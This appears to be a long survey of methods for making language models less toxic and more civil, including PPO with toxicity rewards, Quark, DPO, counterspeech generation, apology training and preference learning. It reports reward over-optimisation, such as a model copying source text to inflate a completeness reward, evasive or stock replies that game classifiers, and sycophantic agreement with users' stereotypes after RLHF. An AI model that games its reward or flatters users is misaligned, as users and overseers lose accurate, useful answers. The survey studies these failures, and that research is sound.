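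The two reinforcement learning runs used different penalties, with β set to 0.3 for the whole-reply reward and 0.1 for the sentence reward. Wu and colleagues chose these settings to give both runs similar perplexity, which is a fair basis for comparison, but some of the difference in toxicity probably comes from the lighter penalty. The more precise reward seems to need a lighter penalty to keep the text fluent.

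Toxicity also fell much faster during training with the sentence rewards, according to Wu and colleagues' published curves. This requires one request to Perspective per sentence instead of one per reply. Cao and colleagues likewise found that the critic's rewards made learning faster. Training on the critic's rewards alone even beat training on Perspective's reward alone, although Perspective's own score was the measure of success. Information about where the toxic words are seems to have helped more than the exact score used in the test.

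More recent work speeds up training by choosing which replies to learn from. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Learning from some sampled replies would lower the expected reward on other prompts. The method uses fresh replies to estimate which parameter changes would raise the reward, then discards the replies that push against those changes, separately for each layer of the model. In the best configurations, it reached ordinary PPO's step-80 reward about five times faster and ended with about a tenth of the toxicity.

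### Sorting replies and comparing pairs

PPO needs a value model and careful tuning, so researchers have looked for simpler ways to use the same scores. Ximing Lu and colleagues introduced Quark in 2022. It collects replies from the model, sorts them into levels by reward, and puts a marker for each reply's level in front of its prompt. It then trains the model to predict the replies from the marked prompts, using the usual next-token loss plus a KL penalty. To get a harmless reply, the user puts the highest level's marker before the prompt. Quark repeats the cycle with new replies generated under that marker, so the pool of replies keeps improving.

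Quark sorts replies into levels using only the order of their scores. If Jigsaw rescaled Perspective's scores without changing their order, Quark would assign every reply to the same level as before, while PPO would receive different rewards. But the levels are relative, so even a pool of entirely harmless replies has a lowest level, and the model learns to avoid the replies in it.

Cao and colleagues compared methods on a related task, steering GPT-2 Large from negative prompts towards positive text. PPO produced positive continuations 43.1 per cent of the time, and Quark 46.6 per cent with slightly better fluency. Their own method, which adds a critic to PPO, reached 59.1 per cent. Quark's advantage over plain PPO was modest, and the critic's more precise reward made a larger difference.

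Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the numerical reward altogether. It uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, which for detoxification can be a harmless and a toxic reply. In the ideal model described above, the difference between two replies' rewards equals β times the difference between their log-ratios. DPO therefore trains the log-ratios directly, by minimising

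−ln σ(β[ln(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − ln(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the harmless reply and halves that of the toxic one, the loss with β at 0.3 falls to 0.51.

A preference pair records which reply is better but not by how much. If a developer builds pairs from toxicity scores, a pair scored 0.30 and 0.31 counts as much as one scored 0.02 and 0.95, unless someone removes the near-ties. The loss also falls when both replies become less likely, as long as the toxic reply's probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to replies outside the pair, which may be worse than the harmless one.

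Studies of models' internals suggest that DPO suppresses toxic writing without removing the ability to produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues found parts of GPT-2 that promote toxic words when activated. DPO barely changed these parts, but the model learned small shifts in its activations that avoided triggering them. The researchers could make the model toxic again by making those parts easier to trigger. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yushi Yang and colleagues found that those parts explain only a minority of the effect, which comes mostly from small changes spread over many neurons. A low toxicity score after training is therefore stronger evidence of how a model normally writes than of what someone could get it to write after altering it.

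### Low scores from poor replies

The reply "The council meets on Tuesday" receives nearly the full reward whatever the shopkeeper asked. The reward doesn't measure whether a reply answers her question, so a bland reply receives a higher reward than a useful one with a slightly higher toxicity score. The KL penalty helps only because the original model usually stays on topic. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training raises the reward but makes the replies worse in ways the reward doesn't measure.

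A second experiment by Wu and colleagues, on question answering, shows how quickly this can happen. They trained a model with three rewards, for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When they left out the relevance reward, the completeness reward rose from 0.27 to 0.74. The model raised it by copying large parts of its source passages, which the completeness reward alone would not have revealed, and its average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens.

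The clearest evidence on evasive replies comes from *Adversarial DPO* (Kim and Lee, 2024). Kim and Lee first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on dialogues. Another language model then chose the better of two sampled replies to each message, and they used DPO to train Llama 2 on those choices. GPT-4 judged the results on two sets of conversations, one in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful and one of ordinary friendly chat.

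| Training | Toxic, provoked | Evasive, provoked | Toxic, friendly | Evasive, friendly | Coherent, friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.7% | 35.1% | 0.2% | 9.4% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 0.0% | 23.7% | 81.5% |
| DPO, starting model had also learned toxic replies | 0.2% | 41.5% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 87.7% |
| Adversarial DPO, same starting model | 1.2% | 33.9% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 98.0% |

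DPO nearly eliminated toxic replies to provocation, but more than half of the replies became evasive. In friendly chat, where toxic replies were already rare, training removed about 2 toxic replies per 1,000 and added about 143 evasive and 98 incoherent ones. A toxicity score would show only the small drop in toxic replies.

In one of the provoked conversations, a user says his boss fired him for a single mistake and asks for help burning down the boss's house. The model trained with DPO replies with a request to hold on while it works out his question. The adversarial version replies with advice not to resort to violence, sympathy about his job and a suggestion to talk to a friend or relative. Both replies are harmless in wording, but only the second addresses his situation.

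Adversarial DPO gives the model clearer examples of what to avoid. Kim and Lee first fine-tuned a model on normal and toxic dialogues, marking the toxic ones so that the model would write toxic replies when given the marker. The training loss combines the usual preference between two ordinary replies with a second term that makes these toxic replies less likely. Because toxicity has its own examples, the model should be less likely to learn to avoid everything in a rejected reply.

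This version's starting model was already less evasive in friendly chat (2.2 per cent), so the fairest comparison is with ordinary DPO from the same starting model. Compared with that, the adversarial term reduced evasive replies to provocation from 41.5 to 33.9 per cent but raised toxicity from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, or from one or two of the 772 replies tested to about nine. A company running a public chatbot might still prefer the more evasive model. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences between rows may be chance.

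Some harm doesn't affect the reward because the classifier doesn't detect it. A condescending reply such as "It must all look very simple from behind a till" would probably receive most of the available reward, so training would do little to discourage it. If polite contempt and an insult fit a prompt equally well, the contempt receives the higher reward.

A biased classifier causes the opposite failure. A reply that begins "As a gay man who has shopped there for years" loses reward for mentioning the speaker's identity, so the model learns to avoid such mentions. Faal and colleagues therefore built their reward from a classifier trained on about 1.8 million comments to predict toxicity with less bias against identity terms. They report that GPT-2 trained with this reward was less toxic on automatic measures than with earlier methods, including after prompts that named social groups. Correcting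 the reward before training starts is better than relying on a KL penalty to contain the reward's errors.

### Circular grading

The detoxification experiment by Wu and colleagues used Perspective both to reward the model and to evaluate it after training. The prompts also depended on Perspective, because they came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentences chosen by their Perspective scores. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop of this kind across much of the field, in which one tool produces labels, models learn from them, and the same tool grades the models. A model that reproduces the tool's errors is then graded as correct.

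An invented example shows the size of the distortion. A model writes 1,000 replies before training and 1,000 after, and careful readers sort the relevant ones into three kinds.

| Kind of reply | Does the classifier flag it? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | Yes | 80 | 5 |
| Polite contempt | No | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless mention of being gay | Yes | 10 | 1 |

The classifier's count falls from 90 to 6, a reduction of 93 per cent, while the number of disrespectful replies falls from 100 to 45, or 55 per cent. Training reduced disrespect, but the fall in the classifier's count overstates the improvement because it leaves out the doubling of polite contempt and includes the disappearance of nine harmless replies.

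Evaluation is most circular when the same score serves as both the reward and the grade. Hartmann and colleagues include DExperts among their examples, but its case is less circular because its expert and anti-expert were trained on human annotators' votes on Jigsaw's comments, not on the output of Perspective, the grader. Perspective was also trained on human judgements of comments, so it and DExperts may share some errors.

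Grading a model with the same score used as its reward can still show whether the effect of training generalizes. If toxicity falls on prompts that weren't used in training, then training has changed how the model writes in general, and a study that compares two training algorithms may need to show little more. Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model learns faster from rewards for each sentence than from one reward for the whole reply. Their results support that it does, but don't establish how much less offensive a reader would find the text.

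### Independent classifiers and human ratings

The easiest remedy is to grade with a classifier that was not used in training. In the example above, a second classifier that flagged every open insult, half of the polite contempt and no harmless mentions would show a fall from 90 to 25, or 72 per cent. That is closer to the readers' 55 per cent than the first classifier's 93 per cent was.

Hu and colleagues used different classifiers for reward and evaluation. The reward came from a hate speech classifier that Vidgen and colleagues had published in 2021, and the main evaluation used da-electra-hatespeech-detection. That is an odd choice because the "da" stands for Danish and the prompts are in English, so its scores alone would be weak evidence. However, the improvement over ordinary PPO also appeared when three other toxicity classifiers were used for evaluation, so it is unlikely that the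 training had merely exploited the quirks of one classifier.

Grading a model with a different classifier from the one used as reward doesn't guarantee an independent check. Detoxify was trained on data published by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, so a model trained with Perspective as reward may pass when graded by Detoxify because both tools missed the same things. Even classifiers with separate training data may all overlook sarcasm, since they score a remark without the conversation around it. Agreement among several classifiers is therefore stronger evidence of a decline in open insults than of a decline in contempt.

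Language models can grade a wider range of qualities. Kim and Lee, for example, used GPT-4 to grade evasiveness and coherence. To check its grades, people rated 300 of the 772 replies to provocation, and the F1 between their judgements and GPT-4's was 0.78. That is adequate for detecting a rise in evasiveness from 35 to 56 per cent, but less reassuring for a difference as small as 0.2 versus 1.2 per cent. Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers who use a language model as a judge of toxicity to publish its settings and instructions.

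Human ratings remain the most informative check. Wu and colleagues used them for question answering, though not for detoxification. They found that a model trained on a single overall preference reward made fewer factual errors than before but wrote more passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. The raters found this because they marked each kind of error separately. If they had given only an overall rating, the gain in accuracy might have hidden the other problems.

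Raters checking a model trained on toxicity scores need to read a random selection of low-scoring replies as well as those the classifier flagged. If they read only the flagged replies, they will find the classifier's false alarms but none of the insults it missed. They also need to see the messages that prompted the low-scoring replies, because a sneer or an evasion may be recognisable only in context.

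Researchers who use Perspective for rewards or grades will soon have to replace it anyway, because it is closing. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise calibrated classifiers that anyone can download. But a developer who uses the same classifier for both the reward and the grade will again be evaluating the model with the score it was trained to improve.

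## Training replies for the civility of what follows

A toxicity reward depends only on the words of a reply. The courteous sneer at the shopkeeper gets most of that reward even if it starts a week of insults, and the swearing reply loses some even if the shopkeeper answers it with better figures. Some researchers therefore train a model to write replies that are likely to lead to a civil conversation, however the replies sound. In principle this would penalise polite contempt, because people tend to respond badly to it.

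Most of this work concerns counterspeech, which challenges hateful comments. *CounterGeDi* (2022) takes the older approach of targeting the qualities of the reply itself. It uses guided decoding to make generated counterspeech more polite, less toxic or more emotional. It measures success by scores for those same attributes, although a reply that scores very well for politeness can still enrage its recipient.

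Evidence about the newer target, the civility of what follows a reply, is easy to overstate because the effects reported can be predicted, rated or observed. A predicted effect is a classifier's forecast of what will follow a reply. A rated effect is a person's opinion of what would probably follow. An observed effect is a change in what people go on to post, which only a field experiment can show.

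### Four ways to aim at a civil conversation

In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024), Hong, Luo and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write counterspeech to hateful Reddit comments. The comments came from an existing collection that included replies written by crowdworkers, so the researchers could compare the model's replies with human ones. They kept 2,843 pairs of comment and reply for testing.

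Hong and colleagues first trained two classifiers on Reddit conversations. Given a hateful comment and a reply to it, one predicts whether the conversation incivility score of the discussion that follows will be low, medium or high. The other predicts whether the hateful commenter will return with a comment that isn't hateful, return with another hateful one, or not return. Hong and colleagues consider a return without hate the best outcome, since it suggests that the reply changed the commenter's behaviour.

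The simplest of their four methods was prompting. In one version of the prompt, the researchers asked only for a counterspeech reply, and in the other they added "so that it could lead to low incivility in the follow-up conversations". In the second method, the model wrote five or ten replies and the researchers kept the one that the classifier most confidently labelled "low". The third was fine-tuning, either on real Reddit replies that had preceded civil conversations or on existing collections of counterspeech. One of these collections, CONAN, contains replies to anti-Muslim comments. Experts from campaigning organisations wrote the replies, and a language model helped to expand them.

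The fourth method was reinforcement learning. A reply earned 2 points if the classifier predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The medium level includes replies that nobody answers, so a reply that ends the discussion can earn half the maximum.

Rewarding the label also discards the classifier's uncertainty. Suppose the classifier gives one reply a 40 per cent chance of low incivility, 25 per cent of medium and 35 per cent of high. "Low" is the most likely level, so the reply earns 2 points. Another reply has chances of 30, 65 and 5 per cent, so it is labelled "medium" and earns 1 point. If the reward were the expected number of points, the first reply would earn 1.05 and the second 1.25. Training on labels favours the first reply, although the classifier rates it seven times as likely to start a highly uncivil conversation.

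The table shows the share of test comments for which each method produced a reply with a prediction of low incivility. Two graduate assistants also rated 50 replies from each of three methods, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether each reply suited the setting, whether it was relevant to the comment, and whether it was effective, which the researchers defined as likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation.

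| Source of the replies | Predicted low incivility | Rated suitable | Rated relevant | Rated effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | – | – | – |
| Prompt asking for low incivility | 54% | – | – | – |
| Same prompt, best of ten replies | 86% | 50% | 88% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 74% | 76% | 72% |
| Crowdworkers | 27% | – | – | – |

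By the classifier's predictions, choosing among ten replies was the best method and fine-tuning on CONAN did not improve civility. The raters ranked these two methods in the opposite order. The classifier predicted high incivility after half of the CONAN model's replies, but the raters considered 80 per cent of its replies effective.

Fine-tuning on Reddit replies that had preceded civil conversations didn't help either, and about a fifth of the results were labelled "low". What follows a reply depends heavily on who reads it, so the training replies may have had little in common for the model to learn.

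### What the predictions are worth

The same classifier produced the predictions, supplied the reward in reinforcement learning and selected the best of ten replies, so a high share of "low" labels is almost guaranteed. With the plain prompt, selecting the best of ten raised that share from 23 to 69 per cent without any change to the model or its instructions.

The classifier was also weak. On real conversations, only 32 per cent of the replies it labelled "low" had led to low incivility, and it gave that label to 27 per cent of all the replies that had. If about a quarter of all replies lead to low incivility, as the definition of the levels implies, then about 23 per cent of the replies with other labels had done so, compared with 32 per cent of those labelled "low".

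If these rates also held for generated text, the plain prompt would lead to low incivility roughly 0.23 × 32 + 0.77 × 23 = 25 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning roughly 0.77 × 32 + 0.23 × 23 = 30 per cent. The headline rise from 23 to 77 per cent in the predictions would then correspond to a rise of about five percentage points in real conversations. The true rise is probably smaller, because training favours replies that the classifier overrates.

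Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is imperfect but argue that it can reliably predict which of two replies will lead to the better conversation. Their evidence is the test by Yu, Blanco and Hong, which used only replies with extreme scores, so it doesn't show that the classifier can do this for two ordinary replies.

Another result suggests that the two classifiers reward a general manner of writing. The researchers trained one model for low incivility and another to bring the hateful author back without hate. The second classifier predicted such a return after 71 per cent of the first model's replies but only 62 per cent of the second's, even though the second model was trained for that outcome.

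### Why the raters disagreed

The prompted replies were relevant but often in the wrong form. Some were essays, letters or scripts with several speakers. One reply to a comment about transgender people had a title, an introduction and a greeting to "fellow Redditors". The classifier may have scored such replies higher because a courteous essay contains few of the angry words and negations that tend to precede uncivil conversations, but a person can easily see that people don't normally write this way on Reddit.

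The fine-tuned replies were short and sometimes sharp. The raters approved of one that told a commenter that anyone who thinks women will never be the main market for video games is "living in a fantasy world". It is blunt and addresses his claim directly, much like the swearing reply to the shopkeeper. They gave a bad rating to a reinforcement learning reply that lectured a commenter about a slur and ignored his complaint about a magazine article.

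However, the ratings are too few and too uncertain to settle which method works best. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 40 effective replies to 27, a wider gap than chance would usually produce with 50 replies each. Its lead over reinforcement learning, 40 to 36, could easily be chance. The two raters initially agreed about effectiveness on 64 per cent of the replies. If each rated about the same share of replies effective as in the final labels, they would have agreed on 57 per cent by chance, which gives a kappa of only about 0.16. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and neither could know what would have happened on Reddit.

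One variant scored well even though it apparently ended up repeating a handful of stock replies. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on the crowdworkers' replies and then applied reinforcement learning for low incivility. The share of replies labelled "high" fell from 62 to 2 per cent. But the ratio of different words to total words was 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.09 for the crowdworkers, and the model used no word that the crowdworkers hadn't.

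The usual quality checks didn't reveal how small this variant's vocabulary was. On GRUEN, an automatic measure of how well written a text is, its replies scored 0.80 and the crowdworkers' replies scored 0.74. A related model, trained to get people who had posted hate to return without it, had a vocabulary almost as small and got the highest GRUEN score, 0.87. GRUEN scores each reply separately, so a model can repeat the same well-written sentence thousands of times without lowering its score.

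### Accepting criticism civilly

*SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) studies how a chatbot should respond when a user objects to something offensive it has said. The researchers took conversations in which someone, usually while provoking a chatbot, had made an unacceptable remark. Crowdworkers wrote an objection to each remark, and others wrote a considerate answer to the objection. After checks, 7,881 dialogues remained.

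The researchers fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot on these dialogues, mixed with ordinary conversation. Before fine-tuning, it apologised in 19 per cent of its answers to criticism and often defended the remark or ignored the complaint. Afterwards it apologised in about 90 per cent. When asked which of two answers would lead to a more civil conversation, people chose the fine-tuned model over the original 83 per cent of the time. They also preferred it 81 per cent of the time to a version that changed the subject whenever it detected something unsafe. They showed no significant preference between its answers and human-written ones.

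The apologies were repetitive, though. Five sentences made up 85 per cent of the model's answers to criticism, and the most common was a promise to "reflect on that". The model couldn't do so, because complaints changed nothing in the system, and it might repeat the offence in the next conversation. A person who apologised this way would stop seeming civil after repeating the offence.

The model also sometimes apologised for things it hadn't done. In one conversation it mentioned that American women could not vote until 1920, and when the user called this sexist, it apologised. Ung and colleagues had included ordinary conversation in the training to limit such errors, and in normal chat the model rarely apologised without cause. Raters judged single answers, so the study doesn't show whether users who received an apology stayed calmer. The models were also small by current standards.

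### How human the replies seem

Stock phrases matter more in public counterspeech, because readers may dismiss a reply that looks automated. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compared about 54,000 replies from Llama 2 with about 29,000 written by Reddit users and crowdworkers. The generated replies came from prompting, choosing among several candidates, fine-tuning, and the reinforcement learning method of Hong and colleagues. Three members of Hong's team also worked on this study.

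A classifier identified the replies from reinforcement learning almost perfectly, with an F1 that rounds to 1.00, and two research assistants scored 0.94. Fine-tuned replies were much harder to recognise. The classifier scored 0.86 on these and the assistants 0.55, little better than guessing.

The assistants also scored replies for politeness and for specificity, meaning how closely a reply addressed the comment it answered. Reinforcement learning produced the most polite and least specific replies, with a median specificity of 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The median for prompted replies was 3, and most fine-tuned replies scored between 3 and 4. Reddit users were less polite than any of the models, but many of their replies scored 4 or 5 for specificity.

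Training for a civil outcome thus produced a model whose replies were polite but not very respectful, because they said little about the comment they were answering. A general appeal to kindness might still calm a thread, but neither study tested this.

Hong and colleagues report that only 27 per cent of human replies were likely to lead to low incivility, but these came from crowdworkers. Song and colleagues found that the crowdworkers' replies were often templates such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", and had a median specificity of 2.5. People who answer hate speech because they care about it may do better.

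Sounding human isn't a sufficient goal either, because rudeness can make a reply sound human. Song and colleagues also warn that a model people can't distinguish from a neighbour could manipulate them.

### Tailoring replies to the reader

Giving the model more information about the conversation might help if vague replies are the problem. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima and Cresci, 2024) reported that replies adapted to the discussion and its author could seem more persuasive than generic ones. The larger follow-up, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

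The researchers set up 36 versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and had each one answer the same 128 toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. Some versions received earlier messages from the thread or ten of the commenter's previous posts. Some were trained further on Reddit conversations or collections of counterspeech. About 4,800 crowdworkers then rated replies from seven versions, including the basic one. Among other things, they judged whether a reply would persuade the commenter to return in a more civil manner.

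Adding information to the prompt gave the best results. When the prompt included both the earlier messages and the commenter's posts, raters who saw only the comment and the reply found the model's replies significantly more persuasive than the basic version's. Among raters who also saw the context, only the version with just the earlier messages had a significant advantage. The four fine-tuned versions tested did worse than the basic one on nearly everything, though they seemed less artificial.

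This appears to contradict the ratings collected by Hong and colleagues, where fine-tuning did best. The length of the replies may explain part of the difference. Prompted replies in the earlier study could be as long as essays, while replies from the untuned versions here averaged 56 to 74 tokens. Replies from the fine-tuned versions averaged 12 to 19 tokens, and between a fifth and two-fifths of them were fragments, cut short or copied from the toxic comment. In the worst version, 91 per cent of the replies did not try to moderate the commenter, for example by asking them to stop or appealing to a norm. Whether fine-tuning helps or hurts seems to depend on what the model learns to imitate.

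Automatic measures again failed to predict the ratings. Cima and colleagues ranked the seven versions by measures such as word overlap, readability and Perspective's toxicity score. The rank correlation with the human rankings was −0.05 when raters saw no context and −0.43 when they did. With only seven versions, even −0.43 could be chance, but the correlation should have been clearly positive if the measures were useful. The raters also agreed very little about which replies were better, which the averages don't show.

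### Whether real conversations improve

The ratings in all these studies came from onlookers. The person who wrote the hateful comment may react differently. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review, found that counterspeech by people reduced later hate speech in some studies and encouraged more in others. The result depended on who was speaking, whom the hate was aimed at and which strategy the reply used.

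In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned four strategies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic messages on Twitter. They found that replies asking senders to take a minority's perspective reduced the senders' hate speech and its spread.

Generated replies have a poorer record. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports a field experiment with 2,664 participants on X (formerly Twitter). The experiment varied the strategy of the reply and whether a language model had tailored the reply to the hateful post, and a control group received no reply. According to Cima and colleagues' summary, a generic warning reduced later hateful posting, while tailored replies could increase toxicity.

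This doesn't directly contradict the survey in which tailored replies seemed more persuasive, because tailoring means different things in the two studies. Bär and colleagues call a reply contextualised if the model wrote it in response to the particular post. Every version in the survey meets that definition, including the one called generic. The survey's best versions also drew on earlier messages or the commenter's history, which the experiment on X didn't test. But the experiment shows that fitting a reply to the post isn't enough, and that a plain warning can do better.

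*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic posting on Reddit without generated text. The researchers wrote 35 replies using seven strategies, such as apologising, appreciating the other person's views or posting a calming meme. Between November 2019 and April 2020, their program detected personal insults and posted these replies to about 2,700 randomly chosen users. About 21,000 others received none.

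In the abstract, the researchers conclude that automated replies can effectively reduce insults and that appreciation works best. But in their results, users who received a reply were as likely as those in the control group to post another insult in the following week. They posted 1.22 insults on average, compared with 1.14 in the control group, though a few very prolific users could account for that difference.

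The evidence for the replies comes from people who often insulted others. In the researchers' model of insult counts, a reply predicted fewer insults from these users but slightly more from users who had rarely insulted anyone. The coefficients imply that the effect changes direction when about 5 per cent of someone's comments in the previous month were insults. Appreciation followed the same pattern, with larger effects in both directions. A platform might therefore reserve such replies for frequent insulters, but it should test that rule on new users first, since the researchers examined many combinations of strategy and outcome.

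Longer exchanges haven't clearly worked either. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities to invite people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot. Among the 893 participants, they observed no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month compared with a control group. Chatbots have changed people's beliefs in laboratory studies, but changing how someone behaves among strangers for a month may be much harder. An experiment of this size could also miss a small improvement.

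None of these field experiments posted replies from a model trained on predicted outcomes, so Hong and colleagues' method remains untested on real conversations. They chose not to post its replies because doing so would be difficult and "arguably unethical". The worry is reasonable when the people receiving the replies haven't agreed to take part, but working with a forum's moderators, as Foote and colleagues did, would at least give the community a say.

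The test wouldn't have to be enormous. If training raised the share of civil conversations from 25 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 1,250 conversations in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly the size of the experiment on X. They would also have to record how many of the replies got an answer, so that they could tell a real improvement from a lack of responses.

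## Learning a respectful style from human preferences and written principles

Developers usually train chatbots to be respectful without using a civility score. People or other language models compare two or more replies to the same message and choose the best one, and training makes similar replies more likely. Nobody has to define civility, but a respectful tone affects the training only as far as it affects these choices.

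### From choices to a reward

The common form of this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a model on the replies that people chose. They then train a reward model, which gives each reply a number r, so that its numbers predict the choices. If people compare replies A and B, the predicted probability that they choose A is

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

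For each choice, training penalises the reward model by −ln of the probability it assigned to the option actually chosen. The trained model's score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty as before. Direct preference optimisation uses the same choices to train the language model without a separate reward model.

Suppose the shopkeeper asks a chatbot to check her figures on the high street, and people compare possible replies. When two replies differ only in courtesy, 60 per cent choose the courteous one. When they differ only in whether they find the gap in her figures, 80 per cent choose the one that finds it. Courtesy is worth ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and finding the gap is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the two values add up, a rude reply that finds the gap scores 0.98 higher than a courteous one that misses it, so about 73 per cent of people would choose the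 rude reply.

Even a mild preference can have a large effect when nothing competes with it. If the original model writes the courteous and rude versions equally often, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the ideal model writes the courteous version about 60 times as often as the rude one (e^(0.41/0.1) ≈ 60). This may be why chatbots are so reliably polite even though few people choose a reply for its politeness. Other mild preferences, such as a liking for being agreed with, can be amplified in the same way.

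### What people reward in a reply

Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, examined what people favour when they make these choices. They used 7,960 English conversations between 21 language models and 1,394 people from 74 countries. In each conversation, the person wrote an opening message, saw two to four replies, rated each one on a 100-point slider and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers scored the opening messages and replies with Perspective for toxicity and for bridging attributes, its measures of constructive qualities. They then estimated how each score related to the ratings, holding the other scores constant.

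The table shows the change associated with a 0.1 rise in each score, calculated from the published coefficients. The paper's percentages differ (for example, 18 instead of 10.9 for reasoning and nuance) because they are a tenth of the effect of a rise from 0 to 1, which is not the same as the effect of a 0.1 rise.

| Attribute of the reply | Odds of getting the highest rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
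| Reasoning and nuance (multiplied together) | +10.9% | +12.9% |
| Compassion | no clear effect reported | +1.8% |
| Curiosity | +3.3% | −1.6% |
| Personal story | −4.3% | −6.3% |
| Toxicity | +7.6% | −6.4% |

People rewarded reasoning and nuance far more than any form of warmth, and rewarded them about twice as much in conversations about controversial subjects as in those with no set theme. The researchers do not report an effect of respect on either measure. People's dislike of personal stories makes sense, since a language model has no personal experiences and would have to invent them.

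Training a model on the ratings would discourage toxicity, but training it on which reply came top would encourage it. Kyrychenko and colleagues take this as a sign that reducing ratings to choices loses important information. The positive link between toxicity and coming top arose in conversations about controversial subjects, and it may partly reflect Perspective's errors. A reply that engages with a question about immigration or religion has to name social groups, which tends to raise its toxicity score, while an evasive reply can avoid naming them.

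Preferences also differed among users. Those under 45 rated toxic replies and personal stories lower than older users did. People who thought an AI system should reflect their own values gave more credit for curiosity and less for reasoning and nuance. Preferences for compassion, respect and affinity (a sense of shared interests) were fairly similar across age, gender, ethnicity and views about values.

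People who wrote toxic messages tended to rate toxic replies higher than other people did. A toxic opening message was also the strongest predictor of a toxic reply from the model, although it predicted a more compassionate one too. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that a chatbot that adapted to each user's ratings could therefore become steadily ruder to users who were rude to it. To keep the respectful style that suits most people, the developer would have to limit how far the model could adapt.

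### Preferred replies that are still toxic

A preferred reply only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be rude. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, scored the toxicity of about 100,000 pairs of replies from a collection that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless chatbots. The average score was 0.13 for the preferred replies and 0.18 for the rejected ones. Scores were above 0.5 for 5.7 per cent of the preferred replies and 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones.

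The researchers then trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on this collection. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies slightly raised toxicity, probably because the models imitated the toxic ones among them. Training them to favor the preferred reply over the rejected one then lowered toxicity, since the rejected reply was usually more toxic. The net change was small enough to be due to chance.

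The training had a much larger effect on how often the models agreed with users. When a user stated a stereotype about a group and asked whether the model agreed, the share of answers that agreed rose from less than 40 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness had taught the models to go along with whatever the user claimed. Such a model can be polite to the user while endorsing contempt for other people.

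These models are small and old, and the experiment left out precautions that companies had already adopted, such as extra safety labels and separate rule-based rewards. The experiment shows the effect of general preference data alone, so it is a poor guide to how toxic current commercial chatbots are.

### Learning from votes

Reddit votes are a cheaper source of human preferences than paid raters, because users vote on one another's comments for free. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used these votes to train a reward model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. A comment counted as successful if its score was at least 40 per cent of the score of the comment it answered, so a reply to a comment with 50 points needed at least 20. Given the discussion, the reward model predicted whether a reply would succeed with about 71 per cent accuracy.

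Scott and Roberts trained six language models, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, using a reward model that had learned from Reddit votes. They trained one version of each on ordinary chatbot conversations and another on Reddit discussions. Toxicity fell in five of the six models trained on ordinary conversations (in Falcon-7B, for example, from 0.068 to 0.038). Among those trained on Reddit discussions, it rose in three and fell in three. The reward came from Reddit votes in both cases, so the votes themselves did not generally push the models towards abuse.

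Reddit votes seemed to make the models less truthful. All six models trained on ordinary conversations did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scott and Roberts conclude that votes reward something that conflicts with accuracy, even when the model never trains on Reddit's text. They state that factuality fell in every condition, but their results are more mixed. The three models that scored lowest on general knowledge, all from the Pythia family, improved on TruthfulQA when trained on Reddit discussions.

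Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.03, so the models had not simply forgotten what they knew. However, the researchers did not train a comparison model on an unrelated reward, so some of the loss may come from reinforcement learning with any imperfect reward.

A reward model that predicts votes more accurately can still make a language model more toxic. Scott and Roberts improved the reward model's predictions by adding the name of the community and the time of posting. But training Falcon-1B with this version raised its toxicity from 0.058 to 0.100, whereas training with the original version lowered it to 0.041. Knowing that a comment appeared in a popular community at a busy hour helps predict its votes, but it doesn't help a language model learn how to talk to people. A second model, Pythia-1B, did not become more toxic with the extra information, so the evidence for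 this problem comes mainly from one model.

### Learning manners from political argument

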